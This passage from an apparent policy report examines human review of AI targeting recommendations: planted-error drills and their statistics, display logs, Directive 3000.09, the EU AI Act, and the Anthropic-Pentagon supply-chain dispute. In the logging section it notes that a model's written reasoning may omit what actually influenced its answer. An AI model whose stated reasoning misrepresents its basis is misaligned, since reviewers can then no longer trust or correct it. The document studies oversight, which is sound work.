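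Gan and Gan suggest that people who check AI should do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take regular tests and work under supervision if they fall behind. American nuclear reactor operators already follow similar rules. To keep an active licence, they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming, and every operator takes an annual operating test. Such an arrangement would slow the organisation's work, since reviewers would spend part of their time doing what the software could do faster.

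*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that paying people for independent decisions significantly reduced over-reliance on AI and improved the joint performance of people and AI. An armed force shouldn't pay officers for each rejected target, because they would reject valid ones too. It could instead assess them on how accurately they handle test cases, and stop counting approvals as a measure of success. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career.

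### Logs of what the reviewer saw

Investigators usually need to know more than who approved a strike. A display log records the first screen as it appeared, including the order of the options, anything the software had already selected, and the dates of the images. It also records which tabs the reviewer opened and how long the review took. If the reviewer gave a judgement before seeing the recommendation, the log keeps both answers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that armed forces also preserve the model's reasoning in a form people can read.

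After a strike like the one at Minab, a log could show whether the date of an old image was on the screen and whether the reviewer looked for it. It would also show whether a casualty estimate was on the first screen or in a tab that nobody opened. This would help divide the blame fairly between the reviewer and the people who designed the job.

Logs can also reveal poor review before a disaster, if someone reads them. Suppose tests have shown that 5 per cent of a system's recommendations are bad, and a reviewer has approved 400 in a row. About 20 of those were probably bad, and if errors occur independently, the chance that none were is roughly one in 800 million (0.95⁴⁰⁰). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends comparing how often people override a system with its measured error rate. A reviewer can still override the wrong items, so a plausible rate doesn't prove that the review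 is good.

Logs take up storage and must be kept secure, because a log of targeting screens would be extremely valuable to an enemy. The logs can also be unreliable. Reviewers who know that managers count opened tabs may open them without reading, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer.

### Testing review with planted errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many bad recommendations reviewers miss, but an organisation can measure this by deliberately planting some. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. They advise choosing mistakes that are neither too obvious nor too trivial, assessing the danger beforehand, and explaining the exercise to participants afterwards so that they don't start rejecting good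 advice. Because of the danger, they would run military drills only in a dedicated training environment. They have proposed a trial but report no results.

Planted errors can reveal how much reviewers' accuracy depends on the AI being right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

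For a targeting exercise, staff could take 200 carefully checked proposals and alter 50. Some would now contain a factual error, such as a water tanker labeled as a missile launcher. Others would still be accurate, but the estimate of civilian deaths, placed in a "details" tab, would be one that a panel of commanders and lawyers had already agreed was clearly excessive. Reviewers would know that some proposals were bad, but not which ones or how many.

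Suppose they catch 41 of the 50. The catch rate is 82 per cent, but another 50 cases might have given a different figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is 0.82, *n* is 50, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, which runs from about 69 to 90 per cent. In real operations, these reviewers would approve about 15 of every 50 bad recommendations at the lower end of the interval and 5 at the upper end. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 230 planted cases.

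The overall figure can also hide a weakness. The same 41 catches might divide like this:

| Planted proposals | Number | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually wrong | 30 | 28 | 93% | 79–98% |
| Accurate, with excessive harm | 20 | 13 | 65% | 43–82% |
| All | 50 | 41 | 82% | 69–90% |

This team is good at finding mislabelled trucks but may miss more than half of the proposals that are accurate but should still be refused. More training in reading aerial photographs would not help much with that.

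The test must also count how many sound proposals the reviewers reject, as Gan and Gan point out, because a team could catch everything by refusing everything. They use a standard measure of how well people tell good cases from bad ones:

d′ = z(share of bad cases caught) − z(share of good cases rejected)

In this formula, *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0. A team that catches 82 per cent of bad proposals and rejects 10 per cent of sound ones scores about 2.2. If it still catches 82 per cent but rejects half the sound ones, it scores about 0.9. A team that rejected 82 per cent of all proposals at random would have the same catch rate but score 0.

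Even a large test measures only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. If nobody plants a school that used to be a naval building, the team could score well and still miss one in a real operation. The exercise also contains one bad proposal in four, while real operations might have one in a hundred, and people search harder when they expect to find something. In the test, nobody dies if reviewers miss a case, and no superior is demanding more targets. If only a few reviewers take the test, their answers are not fully independent, and the true uncertainty is wider than the formula gives.

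Cases with no agreed answer need another method. After an officer approves a difficult but lawful strike, the examiner can hide the screen and ask how many civilians it will probably kill. The choice may be defensible if the officer can give a figure, such as "about eight", but an officer who doesn't know has not weighed the deaths.

### Is the moment of decision too late?

Michael Santoro, whose case for upstream accountability the previous section described, thinks efforts like these focus on the wrong moment. His Modern War Institute article argues that a person under extreme time pressure, with no more information than the system has, can't reliably correct it. He says engineers can build into the software any consistent clues that people use to recognise threats, and he sees no reason to expect a stressed person to do better when a situation is too unusual for software trained on extensive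 data.

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) also says that adding a person only at the end of the process gives a "nominal appearance" of control. It points to approaches that consider human choices throughout a system's life, from research and testing to retirement.

Santoro's argument is right about a reviewer who has two seconds, but it depends on the reviewer lacking time and extra information, and an institution can change both. At Minab, a person with time to search online could have learned more than the targeting records showed. Reviewers usually have that time when the target is a fixed building, but not when it is an incoming missile. Careful design also can't predict which file will go out of date. But where planted tests show that the final reviewer catches almost nothing, the institution should stop counting that approval as a safeguard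 and put its effort into earlier checks.

Another objection is that people turn any added step into a routine click. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that requiring an explanation may raise the average result in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a related trade-off, in which a step must interrupt people enough to make them think, but not so much that it overloads them or reduces their trust.

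*Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that having people approve every action at high volume catches fewer errors than letting software act within strict limits and auditing a sample afterwards. The paper reports no experiment on this. It gives software the most freedom when people can quickly undo its actions. For severe or irreversible actions, it requires a person's approval and enough time for an informed review, so its rules would not allow software to order air strikes and have people audit them later.

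In practice, an armed force can answer the objection by using fewer steps and testing each one. A reviewer who has 9.6 minutes per target and must complete three one-minute forms loses almost a third of the time for checking. The force could require the forms only for strikes that are near homes or based on old data, and have someone read a sample of the answers. It could then repeat the planted-error test after six months, when the forms are no longer new to reviewers. If reviewers who fill in a form catch no more bad proposals than those who don't, the force should drop the form so that reviewers have more time to check.

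## What laws, policies and contracts require

Armed forces can adopt most of these measures by choice, but few rules require them to. The law of war already requires attackers to verify targets and weigh civilian harm, whatever software they use. Governments wrote many of the newer laws and policies on AI or autonomy with autonomous weapons in mind, so they often don't cover software that only recommends a strike.

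### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Department of Defense. The current version, dated January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used, but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the phrase refers to decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require a human in the loop. An officer can meet the requirement by assessing the area and releasing a weapon that then finds and attacks targets by itself.

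The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons with no human in the loop. A Pentagon official gave a different impression in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, claiming that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe past practice.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons with software that points out potential targets to an operator or ranks selected targets. The directive would therefore cover a ranking function built into a missile launcher, but not the same function in the Maven Smart System, as long as officials regard Maven as separate from the weapons it supports.

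For the weapons it does cover, the directive requires a display that trained operators can easily understand, that shows the system's status and that provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant staff must also be able to audit the data sources. These rules help operators understand what the machine is doing, but they do not cover how it frames a choice. A display could meet all of them and still preselect plan A and leave the casualty estimate in a "details" tab.

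Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. Weapons that attack only targets selected by a person are exempt from this review, as are certain supervised systems that defend against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The U.S. Congress provision *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* sets notification requirements for these waivers.

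President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, but no new version had become public by early December. The memorandum does not call for extending the directive to decision support. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a human on the loop could do without approving each strike. It also cancels President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the associated guidance.

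In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that rewriting the directive rapidly could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what would protect them if the department shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That interest offers less protection to people in a building that is targeted because its file is wrong, since a reliable missile would still hit it.

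Another Pentagon policy, a 2021 memo, does cover decision support. It sets out six tenets of "responsible AI", which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the tenets were being applied. It surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Four of the ten reported that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

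Some of those projects were at an early stage, and ten officials can't represent the whole department. The GAO also found a broader weakness in enforcement. The office that helps teach staff about the tenets could employ ten people but had only three in February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacancies. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a formal department instruction.

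### Declarations and summits

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. It calls on states to train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use, so that they understand the system's limits and can judge the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This group includes commanders who approve AI-generated targets.

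No outside body checks whether states provide this training, and the training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. The declaration also asks states to make their methods and data sources transparent to the relevant staff, but it has no rule about the order in which options appear or how expected deaths are described.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have also produced voluntary commitments. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a *Blueprint for Action* that calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

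Experts in one session at the first summit, in The Hague, paid more attention to presentation. In *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, Woodcock (2023) reports that Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher on military teams of people and machines, suggested that software could show the advantages and disadvantages of each available action instead of just the action with the highest score, so that users would be more critical and might catch mistakes. But participants also noted that users may not have time to read everything, so explanations need to be brief.

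At the same session, Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked whether the law of war sets a speed limit. The law requires human judgement about each attack, and judgement takes time, so it might be unlawful to run a system at full speed if it produces targets faster than people can judge them. No treaty specifies a minimum time for that judgement.

Another speaker, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska, criticised the phrase "meaningful human control". In her view, it suggests that a person judges the situation independently and that control is either present or absent. When software has already shaped what the person knows, its influence is hard to separate from the person's. A user with five hours to decide also interacts with the system very differently from one who has an hour. This is a good reason for rules to specify what a reviewer must have, such as time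 and access to evidence, instead of only requiring "control". The speakers' ideas did not bind any government.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Their expert group's draft text includes a measure to reduce automation bias among the people who operate autonomous weapons. Because the text covers only those weapons, the measure would not help a commander who approves a list produced by Maven.

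On 21 November 2026 the governments agreed to begin developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to prepare a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had wanted a non-binding agreement after five years, and Russia has also opposed binding rules. Because the convention's members decide by consensus, either country could block a treaty.

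Blanchard and Bruun describe three ways governments could deal with decision support internationally: include it in the existing efforts on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. Including it would let diplomats use what they have learned about human oversight. But an autonomous weapon operates when a mission is carried out, while decision-support software can also help build the target list weeks earlier. Rules for the moment of attack would not cover that earlier work, and adding decision support to the talks could make it harder to reach agreement within two years. A separate process would avoid this delay but would have to start almost from nothing. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider whether such a process is needed, but they acknowledge that the choice will depend on political will.

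### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific binding rule on human oversight among the instruments discussed here, but it doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore use a targeting system that doesn't meet the Act's oversight rules for high-risk civilian AI.

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits. The company that supplies the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, with suitable interface tools. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

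- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for a human decision
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button

The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

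These duties cover much of what the officer in the bakery case lacked. The duty to enable correct interpretation is also closer to a rule on presentation than the Pentagon's directive is, since a supplier might breach it by hiding an important figure. However, Article 14 does not specify where figures should appear, how many alternatives a user should see, or how long a review must last. A supplier might also argue that a warning about automation bias in the manual is enough, but users who are aware of the bias may still fail to resist it. The article doesn't require the planted-error tests that could show the warning is not enough.

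Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, such as facial recognition in a train station. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although both may rely on the same photograph. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

The Act may not help patients with claims like those Cigna refused in bulk. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in health insurance, but doesn't clearly include a private insurer's decision to refuse a particular claim.

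National authorities enforce the Act, and breaches of the high-risk duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

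### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can restrict how an armed force uses its software through a contract or its own usage rules. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its rules, but not to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

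The company's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon had not publicly used Claude in such a weapon, so the disagreement was about a possible future use.

Hegseth held that Anthropic had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Claude was reportedly used in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Congressional Research Service relays reports that Anthropic then asked how the military was using it. Officials feared that the company might disapprove of some operations and limit access to its models. An armed force has good reason not to depend on software that a supplier could switch off during a mission.

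On 27 February, the day before the Iran war began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Pentagon allowed up to six months to replace the company's products.

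Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on 9 March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked them on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused the company's request for a stay. In August, the California court found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

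The two uses that Anthropic refused do not include decision support. If the Pentagon had accepted both limits, Claude could have kept ranking targets and drafting legal justifications inside Maven, as long as a person approved each strike. Public accounts of the dispute mention no contract term about what that person had to see or how long they had to spend reviewing each strike.

Suppliers also have trouble enforcing their rules, because a company can't tell whether a customer is breaking a rule unless it knows how the customer uses the software. Amodei, for example, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. But a supplier with enough access to monitor and stop a forbidden use would have the kind of influence that the Pentagon considers a danger. An independent government inspector with access to classified records could avoid this conflict, since the inspector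 would not need the power to switch anything off.

The June memorandum further weakens suppliers' position. It requires contract clauses or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though it allows exceptions of up to a year.

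### Proposals after Minab

The most detailed bill is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June 2026. It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon.

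These provisions would help investigators after a strike like Minab. They would help a reviewer less before a strike, because they specify what the equipment must allow but not how much time or evidence a person needs. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. Another section would have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes essential military skills, which could provide some of the missing evidence on moral deskilling.

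The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion but covers decision support more clearly. It would extend the department's AI policy to systems that support or materially influence planning, target development, weapon choice and recommendations to attack. Maven supports all of these tasks. The best result for reviewers would combine the House bill's coverage with the Senate bill's more detailed duties. Congress was still considering the annual bill in early December.

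Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose revising Directive 3000.09 to require that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting, and that lawyers review the decision-support system itself. Reviewing 1,000 targets at four stages, for ten minutes each time, would take staff about 667 hours, or 83 eight-hour shifts. Such a rule should also require at least one of the four reviews to use new information.

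In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes a compulsory pause after grave civilian harm. Credible evidence of such harm would trigger three steps:

1. The armed force temporarily suspends the relevant AI system in comparable missions.
2. Independent reviewers examine the data and the approval process.
3. The government publicly explains what part the system played.

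Hudson compares this to the "error budget" used in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new features when a service has failed more than an agreed amount. In March, while the Pentagon was still investigating Minab, it instead made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. A pause would also fit the International Committee of the Red Cross's recommendation to retest or suspend military AI when concerns arise about its safety, reliability or lawfulness.

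This rule could also apply to accurate recommendations, unlike a rule about checking facts. If software correctly predicted that a strike would kill 100 civilians, reviewers could examine whether the commander saw and understood that estimate. The independent reviewers would also provide the audit that is missing when a military investigates itself.

The proposal doesn't define "grave" harm or "comparable" missions, and how often it applied would depend on both definitions. Suppose one strike in 1,000 causes grave harm by mistake. A force that carried out 10 strikes a day would average 100 days between such mistakes. At 1,000 strikes a day, the chance of at least one on the first day is 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The rule would therefore partly limit how fast a force could carry out strikes, which supporters could welcome but a commander in a major war might find unacceptable.

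Suspending the software could also make the next strikes worse if staff had to return to slower methods with more errors. The military would also need to know which strikes involved AI, but it told Airwars it could not determine this. The logs required by the Senate bill would have to be in place first.

### Secrecy, speed and rivals

Armed forces can reasonably object that publishing how they chose a target would show enemies what their sensors detect and how to avoid detection. This is a reason not to publish the target folder, but independent reviewers with security clearance could still read it and publish their conclusions. Some secrecy has little to do with protecting sources. For example, NDTV reports that the Pentagon has not released the April 2026 targeting doctrine, although it is unclassified.

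Technology may outpace any detailed rule. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that lawmakers could create a policy and find it outdated six months later. This is more of a problem for technical standards than for a duty to show the age of an image, which would make sense with any software. The June memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive.

A careful review may also take longer than a battle allows. Rules can make exceptions for urgent decisions. Directive 3000.09 already exempts certain supervised defences against sudden attacks from its senior review. A rule on decision support could similarly exempt responses to incoming missiles while still requiring careful review of strikes on buildings that have stood for years.

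Rivals may ignore rules that the United States follows. The April doctrine warns that enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Congressional Research Service reports that some defence leaders also think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. An international agreement would be hard to verify, because outsiders can count missile silos in satellite images but can't see how long an officer spent on a target.

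Some rules would help a rival more than others. A cap on approvals or a required pause could make a force miss opportunities in a war against an equal opponent. Displaying the date of a photograph, writing "eight civilians will probably die" and recording what the reviewer saw would take very little time. A force also has its own reasons to adopt such measures, since they could help it avoid wasting missiles on mistaken targets such as schools.

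The table compares the rules and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Decision support covered? | What people must do | Who checks | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US Department of Defense | No, only weapons | Exercise "appropriate" judgement | Senior officials, for most autonomous weapons | Clear displays, but nothing on framing |
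| Political Declaration | Nobody legally | Yes | Train users and approvers about automation bias | Each state itself | Transparent methods and data |
| REAIM commitments | Nobody legally | Yes, as military AI | Keep appropriate human involvement | Each state itself | No specific layout rules |
| UN draft text | Nobody yet | No, only autonomous weapons | Reduce operators' automation bias | Undecided | No specific layout rules |
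| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers and users of high-risk civil AI, from December 2027 | Yes, but not for exclusively military use | Understand, question and override outputs | National authorities | Users must be able to interpret outputs |
| Anthropic's two limits | The Pentagon, if it had agreed | No | Keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance | Unclear | None |
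| Senate bill | Pentagon, if passed | At least partly | Exercise "appropriate" judgement and keep records | Testing office and Congress | Adequate monitoring data |
| House bill | Pentagon, if passed | Yes | Follow an updated Pentagon policy | Largely the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon |
| Pause after grave harm | US armed forces, if adopted | Yes | Suspend the system and explain its role | Independent reviewers | Could be examined after a strike |
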